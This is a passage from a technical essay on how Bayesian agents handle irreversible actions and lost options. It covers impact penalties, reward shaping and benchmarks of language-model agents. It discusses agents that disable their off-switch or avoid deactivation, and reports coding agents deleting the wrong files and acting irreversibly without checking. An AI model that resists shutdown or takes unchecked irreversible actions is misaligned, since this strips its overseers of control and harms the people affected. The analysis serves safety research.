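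The guarantee compares the agent only with what is still achievable from its current state, so an agent in a trap where every action gives zero reward counts as optimal. Cohen and colleagues conclude that, given the danger, it seems reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and being bothered that he could never safely find out.

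### What a slightly wrong prior costs

A prior that is nearly right can cost little even if the agent never corrects it. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, compare Thompson sampling under a wrong prior with Thompson sampling under the right one. Let $H$ be the number of steps, $W$ the width of the range of average rewards, and $\delta$ the total-variation distance between the priors, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. The expected loss is at most

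$$2H^2\,\delta\,W.$$

One factor of $H$ appears because the agent has $H$ opportunities to act differently from its well-informed twin. At each step, it does so with probability at most $2\delta$ on average, so the chance that their histories ever diverge is at most $2H\delta$. The other factor appears because, once their histories diverge, the agent can lose up to $W$ on every step.

With 100 steps and a distance of 0.001, the bound is $20W$, when the most the agent could lose is $100W$. With 1,000 steps, the bound is $2{,}000W$, which is uninformative because the agent could lose at most $1{,}000W$. Simchowitz and colleagues show that the dependence on the square of the number of steps is unavoidable in the worst case. In their example, one arm has a tiny chance of being the best, and otherwise its reward reveals which other arm is best. An agent whose prior omits that tiny chance never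 pulls the arm, so it never gets the information.

The bound covers irreversible environments. Simchowitz and colleagues extend it to problems with changing and partly hidden states, without assuming that the agent can recover from its mistakes, because the proof already allows the first wrong action to ruin every step from then on. But the bound applies only to Thompson sampling and similar methods, whose choices shift gradually as their beliefs do. It also compares two agents that explore at random, and even the one with the right prior may make irreversible mistakes.

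This theorem does not cover a Bayes-adaptive agent, because such an agent can switch abruptly from waiting to acting when its beliefs change slightly. A short calculation gives a better bound. Changing the prior by $\delta$ changes the expected difference in value between two plans by at most $\delta$ times the range of that difference. For the single cabinet with the owner's news on the way, acting beats waiting by $B$ if nobody needs the cabinet and by $B-12$ if somebody does, so the range is 12. If the robot assigns probability 0.9 to nobody needing the cabinet when 0.6 is correct, $\delta$ is 0.3 and it can lose at most 3.6. It loses almost that much when $B$ is just above 1.2. Over $H$ steps, the bound is $2H\delta W$, which includes losses from anything the agent destroys.

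Neither bound is much use when the prior is badly wrong. If the agent gives the true environment a weight of 0.001, its prior is 0.999 away from certainty about the truth. The bounds then do not rule out a total loss, and only learning can reduce it.

### Experiments that vary the prior

In *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning*, Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023) tested three priors on an agent crossing a slippery bridge in a grid of 400 squares. Each move goes in the wrong direction 4 per cent of the time. One part of the agent seeks reward, while another keeps Bayesian estimates of where each move leads and vetoes moves that seem too likely to end in danger within two steps. If every move seems too risky, the agent takes the one that seems least risky.

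The uninformative prior treats all directions as equally likely. The rough prior gives a move a 75 per cent chance of going the right way, and the accurate prior gives it the correct 96 per cent. The table shows averages over ten runs.

| Prior | Risk limit | Episodes per run | Crossed the bridge | Entered an unsafe state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | 33% | 500 | 81% | 10.8% |
| Uninformative | 1% | 1,500 | 34% | 27.9% |
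| Rough | 33% | 500 | 85% | 6.4% |
| Rough | 1% | 500 | 77% | 0.1% |
| Accurate | 1% | 500 | 81% | 2.9% |
| Accurate | 0.33% | 500 | 84% | 0.2% |
| None (ordinary trial and error with a penalty) | none | 1,500 | 28% | 66.0% |

At the same 1 per cent limit, the agent with the accurate prior entered unsafe states about 29 times as often as the one with the rough prior. The rough prior overstated the chance of slipping into danger, so that agent kept one square further from the edge. But when Mitta and colleagues tightened the limit for the agent with the accurate prior, it became almost as safe as the other and crossed more often. The advantage of overstating the danger also disappeared when they allowed diagonal moves. At the 1 per cent limit, the agent with the rough prior then made about as many unsafe entries as the one with the accurate prior, and it crossed in only 4 per cent of episodes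 instead of 78.

When the agent had an uninformative prior and a strict safety limit, the limit kept it from gathering the evidence that would have corrected the prior. Near danger, every move seemed too risky, so the agent picked one at random. If nothing bad happened, that move looked safest, and the agent repeated it indefinitely. In one run, it spent much of its time standing still on a single square until it happened to slip off.

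A prior can still matter after a great deal of data. *Priors Matter* (van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan, 2025) studied agents that use neural networks to estimate how much reward each action will bring. Researchers usually choose a bell curve as the prior over the numbers inside the network because it is convenient. In theory, such an agent should do best if it follows Bayes' rule exactly. But in four small video games, it did better when the experimenters made it more confident than the rule allows, which suggested that some of its assumptions were wrong. A prior that made extreme values more likely improved its scores. A prior fitted to networks trained on other games improved them further, and nearly eliminated the advantage of extra confidence in three of the four games.

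van der Vaart and colleagues also found that the agents misjudged how their prediction errors would vary. More data does not cure this kind of mistake, because the agent misreads each new observation in the same way. Correcting it did not help in practice, though, since the more realistic assumption made the networks much harder to train.

In both studies, the experimenters could restart the world after a failure. The results show that priors affect how an agent explores and how quickly it improves, but an agent with only one attempt would not have survived to produce most of the data.

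### Asking for help

An advisor who already knows where the traps are can give the agent evidence that it could not safely collect itself. In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, the agent may hand any decision to an advisor and watch what the advisor does. The agent chooses its plans by a form of Thompson sampling and discards hypotheses that have become very improbable. It takes an action itself only if every remaining hypothesis implies that the advisor might take that action. Otherwise, it delegates.

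Kosoy proves that the share of reward the agent loses shrinks to zero as its horizon grows, even if the environment contains traps. Making the horizon 10,000 times longer reduces the bound on that share to a tenth, while the number of delegations grows roughly tenfold. The agent starts with equal weights on all its hypotheses, and a weaker form of the result holds whichever of them is true. The weights can therefore be wrong, but the list of hypotheses must be finite and include the true environment together with the advisor's true behaviour. The advisor must never enter a trap and have at least some fixed chance of taking the best long-run action in every state.

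Cohen and colleagues' own agent, Mentee, needs less from its helper. It hands control to a mentor more often when it expects to learn more, and it eventually does at least as well as the mentor while deferring less and less. They tested it on a grid where about a fifth of the squares held traps that gave a penalty of 30 per step forever. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Mentee outperformed both the mentor and three agents that explored for themselves, and it deferred on about 7 per cent of steps. Its exploration is only as safe as the mentor, and it could still enter a trap by mistake while pursuing reward. Golden Handcuffs limits this second risk by making the agent pessimistic about anything its mentors have not done.

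Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that has no prior over environments. In each of $T$ rounds, the agent faces a new situation and either acts or asks a mentor what to do. Each action has some chance of causing a catastrophe, and the agent cannot observe this chance. It aims to get through all the rounds nearly as safely as the mentor would.

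Their first result is negative. Unless the agent keeps asking the mentor at a constant rate, in some problems it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, although the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into so many separate regions that the agent cannot ask about most of them. The agent can't infer the right action in one region from the right action in another, so it has to guess in the regions it hasn't asked about. Each wrong guess adds a small risk of catastrophe, and these risks accumulate over many rounds.

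An agent is more likely to learn in time if the mentor's behaviour follows a learnable pattern. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm imitates the mentor in familiar situations and asks the mentor in unfamiliar ones. As $T$ grows, both the extra risk of catastrophe and the share of rounds in which it asks go to zero. Plaut and colleagues assume that the agent knows what general kind of pattern to look for, and that an action the mentor considers right in one situation is nearly as good in a similar one.

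The bounds weaken sharply as the number of features needed to describe a situation grows. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bounds for a million rounds and one feature are an extra risk of 1 per cent and questions in 10 per cent of rounds. With ten features, they rise to an extra risk of 52 per cent and questions in 72 per cent of rounds. These are worst-case guarantees, so a real agent may need far less help. Plaut and colleagues leave open whether an agent can achieve something similar when it gets only one attempt, its actions permanently change what it can do later, and it must earn reward as well as stay safe.

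### Where a wrong prior corrects itself

A robot with a hundred similar cabinets to clear can recover from a wrong prior, because it loses a few cabinets and then treats the rest correctly. An agent in a simulation that restarts can also recover. In both cases, the errors are small compared with what remains, the agent discovers them through its ordinary behaviour, and it has enough time left to benefit. The agent must also give the true hypothesis some prior probability and interpret the evidence correctly.

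If the agent's first serious mistake is irreversible, it needs either a prior that is already close to right or information from outside. Even in a harmless world, it needs something beyond its prior if that prior leads it to avoid the evidence that would correct it. More exploration exposes the agent to that evidence but makes an irreversible mistake more likely. A reliable helper can address both problems, provided that the agent asks before it acts.

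A penalty for lost options can delay an action long enough for information to arrive, though it provides none itself. With $B$ at 2, a penalty of 3.6 on acting today makes the robot that believes 0.9 when 0.6 is correct wait for the owner's news, which gains it 2.8 on average. If it expects her but she never comes, it breaks the cabinet tomorrow with the same wrong belief, and the penalty leaves it 2 worse off.

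## Agents that only approximate Bayesian planning

An agent with a good prior can still undervalue waiting if it cannot finish the planning calculation. The Bellman equation of a Bayes-adaptive agent gives a separate value to every history, and the number of histories grows quickly. If an agent has four actions and each can lead to three observations, there are 12 possible histories after one step and about 62 billion after ten. The single-cabinet example is manageable only because so little can happen in it. Kawaguchi and Araya-López (2013) point out in *A Greedy Approximation of Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Probably Optimistic Transition Model* that exact planning is intractable outside a few special cases, such as bandits with a fixed number of arms. Practical agents therefore use approximations, and some of these omit the value of waiting.

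### What the shortcuts leave out

Many agents plan with the average model, a single decision process whose rewards and transition probabilities are the current averages over everything the agent thinks possible. They update the averages after each observation but plan as if the averages will never change. Lidayan and colleagues argue that standard methods such as Q-learning and policy gradients behave much like this. A robot that plans with the average model reasons exactly as in the naive analysis. It values breaking the cabinet tomorrow at 1.2 whatever the owner may say, so it breaks the cabinet today whenever $B$ is above 0.

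Such an agent might value new information by how much it would reduce the expected loss from the action the agent already favours. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) shows that the expected reduction is always zero, because good and bad reports balance out when the action is fixed. An agent that scores checks this way therefore never has a reason to run one.

Under posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling, the robot has a 0.6 chance of drawing the process in which nobody needs the cabinet, and then breaks it today if $B$ is above 0. Otherwise it draws the process in which somebody does, and breaks it today only if $B$ is above 12. Either way, it treats the drawn process as certain and doesn't expect to learn anything, so when it does wait, it does so by chance. A penalty of 4.8 for acting today would stop it from acting too soon, but when $B$ is between 4.8 and 12 it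 should act and would still wait 40 per cent of the time.

An agent that plans only a short way ahead still accounts for the value of waiting if the new information arrives within its planning horizon. A robot that plans one day ahead makes the right decision about the cabinet if the owner is due tomorrow. If she is due the day after tomorrow, the robot's plan includes no new information, so it behaves like the naive agent.

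| How the robot plans | When it breaks the cabinet today | Average result when $B$ is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly | $B$ above 4.8 | 6 |
| With the average model | $B$ above 0 | 3.2 |
| By posterior sampling | 60% of the time if $B$ is between 0 and 12, always above that | 4.32 |
| One day ahead, owner due tomorrow | $B$ above 4.8 | 6 |
| One day ahead, owner due in two days | $B$ above 0 | 3.2 |

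An agent with a short planning horizon can also miss checks that are useful only in combination. Suppose two neighbours each give an independent report that is right 55 per cent of the time. As before, one report alone is worthless. But if both neighbours say somebody needs the cabinet, the robot should keep it, so the two reports together are worth about 0.24. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) describes a similar omission in a language model that can pay to hand over a task. A short-sighted rule leaves out the "option value" of continuing, which might settle the doubt for less than handing over would.

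Monte Carlo methods look further ahead by sampling some of the possible futures. They can come close to the exact answer, but Kawaguchi and Araya-López note that the sampling slows every decision. Faster methods ignore future learning and compensate with optimism, planning as if the most favourable plausible model were true. This encourages exploration, which is useful when the agent can undo its mistakes. An optimistic robot would assume that nobody needs the cabinet and break it today whenever $B$ is above 0.

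An agent can sometimes establish that waiting is best without solving the whole problem. *When to Commit and When to Defer* (2026) compares waiting and acting now with a third plan, which is to choose the action now but carry it out later. For the cabinet, that plan is worth 1.2. Being able to choose after the news adds 4.8, and acting today adds $B$. The comparison counts each gain only once, and the agent should wait if the gain from the news is at least as large as an upper bound on the gain from acting now.

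### Information and opportunity

Lidayan and colleagues divide the value of the agent's situation into two parts. With $h_0$ for the history at the start, the division is

$$V^*(s,h)=\underbrace{V^*(s,h_0)}_{\text{opportunity}}+\underbrace{V^*(s,h)-V^*(s,h_0)}_{\text{information}}.$$

The value of opportunity is what the physical state would be worth if the agent had learned nothing. The rest of the total value comes from what the agent has learned.

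In the caterpillar example, eating at the weed gives a reward of 21 per step, and moving between the plants gives −5. The bush has food with probability 0.1, in which case eating there gives 150 per step; otherwise it gives nothing. With a discount factor of 0.95, staying at the weed forever is worth 420, while checking the bush and returning if it is empty is worth 600. A caterpillar that plans with fixed beliefs never considers returning. It compares 420 with the 280 it expects from moving to the bush for good, so it stays at the weed and never learns whether the bush has food.

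Once the caterpillar reaches the bush, its opportunity there is worth 637. If it finds food, its prospects rise to 3,000, so the information is worth 2,363. If it finds none, they fall to 394, and by this definition the information is worth −243. The probability-weighted average is about 18, which is positive, as Good's theorem requires.

The cabinet's value can be divided in the same way. At today's beliefs, a standing cabinet will be worth 1.2 tomorrow. The owner's news changes that to 10 or 0, so the information is worth 8.8 or −1.2, with an expected value of 4.8. This equals the quasi-option value, not the value of information in the whole decision, because Lidayan and colleagues' value of information takes the physical state as given.

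They interpret added rewards as corrections for agents that misjudge one of these parts. A bonus for visiting new states helps an agent that ignores information. A bonus for approaching a goal helps an agent that does not yet know the goal is valuable, and a penalty for overextending a robot's joints helps one that does not yet know this is harmful. An added reward misleads the agent when the reward does not track the value it stands for. An agent with a bonus for unpredictable observations may watch a television that flips channels at random and learn nothing useful. A driverless taxi with a penalty for surprise may avoid Times Square because the advertisements there keep changing.

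Of the rewards discussed, empowerment is the closest to an option-preservation penalty, because it rewards the agent for being able to make a large and predictable difference to what happens next. In an earlier experiment, it led agents to barricade themselves against flowing lava that would have left them unable to affect anything.

### When an added reward cancels out

Some added rewards guide a learner without changing what is best. In potential-based shaping, the designers choose a number $\phi$, the potential, for each situation, and add the discounted change in it to the reward. Andrew Ng and others showed in 1999 that this leaves the best policy unchanged in an ordinary Markov decision process. Lidayan and colleagues let the potential depend on the whole history:

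$$F(h_t)=\gamma\,\phi(h_t)-\phi(h_{t-1}).$$

Adding up these rewards with discounting, every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves

$$\sum_{t\ge1}\gamma^{t-1}F(h_t)=-\phi(h_0).$$

The total is the same whatever the agent does, so it cannot affect which behaviour is best. (The proof needs $\gamma^t\phi(h_t)$ to shrink to zero, as it does if $\phi$ has a limit on its size. Without this condition, designers could write any added reward in this form.)

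Their theorem also states the converse, that an added reward is certain to leave every Bayes-optimal agent optimal only if it has this form. To prove this, they take an added reward that favours one action by $\Delta$ more than a potential would, and build a simple, fully known environment in which the other action is better by $\Delta/2$. The agent with the added reward chooses the worse action.

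One test of the theorem used a program that learns to play two-armed bandits. One arm pays with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and the player has ten pulls. The added reward depended on how often the player had pulled whichever arm paid first. When this count was used as a potential, the program found a good strategy sooner and still reached the best one. When the count was used directly as a reward, the program learned to stick with the first arm that paid, even when that was the poor arm.

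In Mountain Car, a car has to rock back and forth in a valley to build up enough speed to reach a flag, and it loses 1 on every step until it gets there. When the car was also rewarded directly for its distance from the bottom, it climbed higher early in training but then learned to avoid the flag and keep collecting the added reward. Using the current distance as a potential prevented this but did not speed up learning, perhaps because the car lost reward whenever it rolled back. A potential based on a smoothed record of its greatest distance so far worked best, and the car learned to reach the flag sooner. Both experiments support the theorem, but they test bonuses for exploring or making progress, not a penalty for lost options.

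### Testing the option-preservation penalties

Designers can turn lost options into a potential. Let $\bar V(s)$ be the expected attainable value from Turner and colleagues' theorem. The added reward is

$$F_t=\gamma\,\bar V(s_{t+1})-\bar V(s_t),$$

and its discounted total is $-\bar V(s_0)$ for every policy.

Tomorrow's attainable value is 6 with the cabinet standing and 1.2 without it, so breaking the cabinet today lowers the robot's added reward by 4.8 compared with waiting. When the job ends tomorrow, the potential drops to zero, and a robot that broke the cabinet loses 1.2 instead of 6, so it gets the 4.8 back. An exact planner foresees this, so its threshold stays at 4.8.

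A robot that looks only at today's reward does not foresee the refund, so it compares $B+1.2$ with 6 and gets the right answer. More generally, a planner that looks $k$ steps ahead has an extra $\gamma^k\phi(h_k)$ at its horizon, which serves as an estimate of the value beyond it. However, the potential does not help an agent that plans through both days with the average model, because that agent foresees the refund and still ignores the news.

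| Agent | Threshold with no added reward | With the potential | With a fixed charge of 4.8 for acting today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 4.8 | 4.8 | 9.6 |
| Average model, both days | 0 | 0 | 4.8 |
| Today's reward only | 0 | 4.8 | 4.8 |

AUP and relative reachability do not cancel in this way. With stepwise inaction as the baseline, an agent that does nothing forever incurs no penalty. For AUP, every term in the sum is then

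$$\big|Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)-Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\big|=0.$$

For relative reachability, the current state and the comparison state are the same, so the loss is again zero. If either penalty were potential-based, its total would also have to be zero for every other behaviour. But neither penalty can be negative, because AUP takes an absolute value and relative reachability ignores gains, so later actions cannot cancel a penalty the agent has already incurred.

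This does not quite prove that the penalties harm a correct agent. In Lidayan and colleagues' proof, the added reward stays fixed while the environment changes, whereas AUP and relative reachability are calculated from the environment and change with it. The following example shows that they can still do harm. Give the robot two auxiliary goals, having the cabinet at the end of the week and having a clear floor by then. If it leaves the cabinet alone on either day, it can still achieve either goal, but if it breaks the cabinet, it can achieve only the clear floor. With each goal worth 1, AUP divides the loss of 1 by the 2 that an idle robot could still attain, so the penalty is $\lambda/2$. Relative reachability gives the same penalty if the only states are "standing" and "broken" and reachability has no discount. With $\lambda$ at 4, the penalty is 2 on either day, and the correct agent's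 threshold rises from 4.8 to 5.6. When $B$ is 5, the agent therefore waits and loses 0.2.

AUP's penalty for losing options can also make a correct agent act too soon, breaking the cabinet before it hears from the owner. Suppose the auxiliary goals depend on how things stand tomorrow evening instead. The penalty for breaking the cabinet today is still 2, because an idle robot could clear the floor tomorrow. But tomorrow is the last chance, so a robot that stays idle then can never clear the floor. Breaking the cabinet tomorrow therefore changes the attainable value of both goals by 1, for a total change of 2. AUP divides this total by what the idle robot could attain, which is now only 1 because it can achieve only one of the goals. With $\lambda$ still at 4, the penalty is $4\times 2/1=8$. If the robot waits, it will gain only $10-8=2$ from breaking an unwanted cabinet tomorrow, so waiting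 is worth $0.6\times 2=1.2$. Acting today is worth $B+1.2-2$, which is better than waiting whenever $B$ is above 2.

An exact Bayesian agent therefore gains nothing from an added reward. A potential-based reward cannot change its behaviour, and any other kind will make it do worse in some problems. An approximate agent may benefit from either kind, but designers have to match the reward to what the agent's approximation leaves out.

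### A constraint in place of exact planning

Researchers were adding reversibility requirements to approximate agents well before AUP. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, studied agents that explore by giving themselves a bonus for visiting unfamiliar places. These methods usually assume that the agent can always return from wherever it goes, which is false for a helicopter that can crash. They therefore allow only policies under which the agent, if recalled at a random time, could return home with at least a chosen probability $\delta$. Because this is a constraint rather than a penalty, a policy that violates it is ruled out however much reward it would earn.

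The requirement has to take the agent's uncertainty into account. For example, a door on the way home might be either always open or always locked, with equal probability. In the average model, it opens on half of all attempts, so an agent that keeps trying is certain to get through, but the real chance is one half. Having a way home in every possible world is also not enough if the agent would not know which way to take.

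Deciding whether any policy meets the requirement is NP-hard, so almost certainly no fast method works in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel replace the requirement with a stricter one that a computer can check quickly. This may rule out some good policies, but they argue that "optimality has already been forfeited", because the exploration bonuses only approximate the solution to a problem too hard to solve exactly.

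A simulated rover explored a map of two square kilometres of Mars for 15,000 steps. It could go down steep slopes but climb only gentle ones.

| Required chance of getting home | Reduction in uncertainty about the terrain | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
| 90% | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
| 70% | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |
| None | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |

Without the constraint, the rover soon got stuck in a crater. Even the strictest version of the constraint more than doubled what the rover learned, and the loosest version did best. A 98 per cent requirement calculated from the average model was as bad as no requirement. The constraint helped because the unconstrained rover's planning did not account for the exploration it would lose by getting stuck. An exact Bayesian planner would already have counted that loss, and might have accepted a small risk of getting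 stuck in the crater for a good enough view.

### Language-model agents

Researchers can measure how well language-model agents make such decisions by giving them problems small enough to solve exactly. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) tested seven models on 324 scenarios in which the agent decides whether to rely on a partner, check the partner's work or help. Each scenario has three decisions and states all the probabilities and costs. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made the optimal choice 99 per cent of the time, and the others did so between 81 and 93 per cent of the time.

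The models skipped some tests that were worth their cost, but they also ran many that were not. In 32 scenarios where the best choice was not to test, Claude Sonnet 5 tested in 29 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. In one case, six models chose a test that cost 0.30 and lowered the expected loss by only 0.046. Of the 108 unnecessary tests across all models, 61 would have been worthless even if free. If a model already tests too much, a penalty on irreversible actions would give it a reason to test even more.

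*Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) studies a case in which gathering information is itself irreversible. The agent can read records and then travel back in time to change something, but whatever it has read stays true. In one story, a dance needs a dragon's head that may not have been loaded onto a van. If the agent looks at a photo that shows the head left behind, it can no longer go back and load the head. Looking lowers its chance of success from 100 to 30 per cent. Good's theorem does not apply, because the same actions are no longer available after the observation. A Bayes-adaptive agent would treat reading as an action with consequences, so it would not look at the photo.

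When reading was harmless, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5 played almost perfectly. When reading could remove options, they read the harmful record in 28, 39 and 56 per cent of episodes, respectively. Their success rates were 82, 76 and 67 per cent, compared with 91 per cent for the optimal policy. DeepSeek Flash read the harmful record in only 4 per cent of episodes.

When every record carried a note warning that reading it could make some changes impossible, the three models' harmful reads fell to between 1 and 6 per cent. The notes did not identify the dangerous records, but the models still read the records they needed. The notes did not help an older model, GPT-4o-mini. The three models could evidently work out the consequences but often did not do so unless prompted. A rough penalty on irreversible steps might serve the same purpose as the notes, though Zhang did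 not test one.

Ordinary tasks rarely come with stated probabilities, so nobody can calculate how far an agent falls short of the Bayesian optimum. Researchers can still check whether it is more careful when it cannot undo an action. In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) tested ten models on pairs of proposed actions, such as moving a file to the bin or deleting it permanently. The models chose to go ahead less often when the action was irreversible, by 17 to 63 percentage points depending on the model. Some of the pairs also differed in other ways, so irreversibility may not explain the whole difference. Every model also paused to ask the user less often when carrying out a task than when judging a proposed action, and for one model the rate fell from 47.5 to 4.2 per cent.

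Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, found that coding agents were hardly more cautious when a mistake would do wider, irreversible harm. They gave the agents vague instructions for managing software systems, with confirmation prompts turned off. The agents acted in 65.5 per cent of runs when a mistake would stay contained, and in 64.0 per cent when it would spread to others and be impossible to undo. The models were older and smaller. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports that coding agents asked to delete an irrelevant file sometimes removed the wrong one because they had not checked which other files depended on it. That check takes almost no effort, so a planner that even roughly estimated the value of information would make it first.

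An agent may have the information it needs without acting on it. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that models moving through small grid worlds often represented the state and the value of actions more reliably than they acted on them. Supplying better beliefs can still help, as in *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026), where explicit prior probabilities improve an agent's choice between exploring further and committing. But Chu and Huang found that stating the exact posterior removed some errors and introduced others.

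Training may work better than a fixed penalty for irreversible actions. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) gives examples from two tasks. In one, an untrained model stocked a shop before learning which goods would sell. In the other, it paid 134 to inspect all 14 candidates even though it had already found the best one. After reinforcement learning on problems with known solutions, the model checked all the goods before stocking the shop, and in the other task it stopped after eight inspections, which cost 27. It had learned to wait for useful information and to stop when more information was not worth the cost, whereas a fixed penalty encourages only the waiting.

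## Whose options the penalty protects

A robot that breaks a cabinet may lose a choice it would have wanted later, and may also take a choice away from someone else. Only the robot's own loss can be a quasi-option value for the robot, and a Bayes-adaptive agent already counts it. Even with a correct prior, the agent ignores the other person's loss unless its reward includes that person's interests.

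Economists make a similar distinction between quasi-option value and existence value, which is what people would pay for something to exist even though they will never use it. Fisher and Hanemann point out that existence value is a separate benefit from use value, but quasi-option value is not if the analyst has allowed for later learning. An analyst can therefore add existence value to a correct estimate of use value without double counting. *Existence Value*, a book chapter on cost-benefit analysis, treats it as an additional category of benefit, but notes that analysts often group it with option value and quasi-option value as "nonuse" benefits. A penalty for lost options can likewise mix benefits that are already counted with benefits that are not.

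### A tenant who shares the workshop

Suppose the designers wrote the robot's reward with only the owner in mind. With the usual payoffs and odds, a correct prior and news from the owner due tomorrow, the robot breaks the cabinet today if $B$ is above 4.8. But a tenant keeps her tools in the cabinet. She would lose 5 whichever day the robot broke it, and the reward doesn't include that loss.

If both people count, breaking the cabinet today is worth $B+1.2-5$ and waiting is worth $0.6\times(10-5)=3$, so the robot should act today only if $B$ is above 6.8. When $B$ is 6, it acts anyway, because its own reward is 7.2 for acting and 6 for waiting. With the tenant's loss included, acting is worth 2.2 and waiting is worth 3.

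A penalty of 5 for breaking the cabinet on either day would help, because it raises the threshold to $4.8+0.4\times 5=6.8$. More evidence would not, since the robot may already know exactly what the tenant will lose. The penalty doesn't double-count the tenant's loss of 5, which appears nowhere else in the calculation. If the robot's reward already covered everyone, the same penalty would make it too cautious. The right penalty would still be 5 if the owner were never coming back and the robot had nothing to learn.

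The tenant's loss may also be uncertain. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that she needs the cabinet, in which case she loses 20 if it is broken, and she will find out tomorrow whether she needs it. An agent whose reward included her could wait to hear from both her and the owner. It would then break the cabinet only if neither of them needed it, which has a probability of 0.45. Waiting would therefore be worth 4.5, and the threshold would be 8.3. With the fixed charge of 5, the threshold is still 6.8. The charge covers the tenant's average loss but omits the 1.5 that an agent could gain by hearing from her before it decides.

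### The agent's abilities as a stand-in for other people's

*Be Considerate* points out that relative reachability, AUP and the future-task method all measure what the agent itself will be able to do. Penalizing the agent's own losses often protects other people too, because nobody can use a cabinet the robot has broken. But if the robot locks the cabinet and keeps the only key, its penalty is small because it can still open the cabinet, even though the tenant can no longer reach her tools.

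One of the paper's experiments is close to this case. Two agents must each make a box in a factory with a single key. The first agent learns how to act, and its reward includes the second agent's reward multiplied by a chosen weight.

| Weight on the second agent's reward | What the first agent does | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
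| Between 1/90 and 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Lets the second agent go first | −33 | −25 |

Returning the key lowers the first agent's reward by 1 and spares the second a loss of 90, so even a very small weight is enough to make the first agent return it. A weight above 1 only shifts the loss from one agent to the other. But the experimenters supplied the second agent's reward. They acknowledge that they have no method for obtaining realistic beliefs about what others want, and that different agents' rewards may be on very different scales.

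### Why AUP charges for gains

Even if an agent's abilities stand in for people's, AUP penalizes the agent for becoming more able, to discourage it from evading shutdown. Turner and colleagues reason that designers need the agent to remain able to pursue the correct goal and people to remain able to give it that goal.

The off-switch gives the owner the option of shutting the robot down. If the robot disables it, the owner loses that option and the robot gains options of its own. AUP uses the robot's gain to detect the owner's loss. The table compares AUP with two other penalties, assuming that the robot correctly predicts the effects of its actions.

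| What the robot does | Its own options | People's options | Penalty on its losses only | AUP | Penalty on people's losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the cabinet | Shrink | Shrink | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Disables its off-switch | Grow | Shrink | No | Yes | Yes |
| Finds a spare storeroom key | Grow | No change | No | Yes | No |
| Locks the cabinet and keeps the key | Hardly change | Shrink | Slight | Slight | Yes |

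Quasi-option value never gives a reason to penalize an extra option such as the storeroom key, so the case for AUP's penalty on gains depends on the need for a safeguard against the agent escaping control. Turner's thesis gives some reason to want one. It proves that, in a range of environments, most reward functions have an optimal policy that keeps the agent's options open and avoids deactivation. As a rough illustration, suppose an agent can reach three final outcomes if it stays on and one if it shuts down. If each outcome is equally likely to be the best under a randomly chosen goal, staying on is best for three goals in four. Rewarding an agent for its own future ability strengthens this tendency, which is why Turner and colleagues warn about agents that resist correction.

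Rohin Shah objected to the two-sided penalty when Turner first proposed it in 2018. He found it very strange to penalize changes in both directions and doubted that the agent could do anything useful. He argued that an AI penalized for every change in what people could achieve would never help them, and he expected a similar result from penalizing changes in the agent's own abilities, to the extent that these resembled people's. Turner replied that people are less likely to switch off an agent when they approve of what it does, so helpful actions should change its prospects less and incur a smaller penalty. Shah thought this would help only in some environments.

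Shah's objection is strong against a two-sided penalty on changes in people's abilities. It is weaker if designers penalize the agent only when people lose abilities, or reward it when people gain them.

### Rewarding people's options directly

One way to measure people's options is empowerment, which an agent can calculate for a person as well as for itself:

$$\max_{p(a)} I(a;s').$$

$a$ is the person's next few actions, $s'$ is the state that follows and $p(a)$ is the probability of choosing each sequence of actions. $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits of information that the actions provide about the resulting state. Someone who can choose among four doors has 2 bits of empowerment if they lead to four different rooms, and none if they all lead to the same room. Recent work usually drops the maximum and uses the person's actual behaviour. Either way, an assistant can try to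 raise her empowerment without knowing what she wants.

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied this idea to coding assistants. When a programmer is writing routine code, her next words are easy to predict, so they have little influence on how the program turns out. Ellis and colleagues took programs that people had written and used a language model to find the longest continuation whose total probability stayed above a threshold. They trained the assistant to supply that continuation and then stop, leaving the next real decision to the programmer.

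Eighteen people compared this assistant with a strong baseline and preferred it 78 per cent of the time. It made 38 per cent fewer suggestions, but people accepted them 31 per cent more often and later deleted 26 per cent fewer of the characters they had accepted. This is encouraging evidence that empowerment can guide an assistant that does not know its user's goal. We can learn little from it about irreversible losses, because a programmer can delete a bad suggestion. The study also did not measure effects on anyone other than the user.

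The approach is known to fail in its effects on other people. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied an assistant that moves boxes around a small grid to help one user while a bystander pursues her own goals. They counted the bystander as disempowered if her empowerment over the episode was lower than with an assistant that acted at random. Each row of the table covers 100 randomly generated layouts, and the percentages give the share in which the bystander was disempowered.

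| What the assistant can do | Trained to raise the user's empowerment | Trained to infer and serve the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

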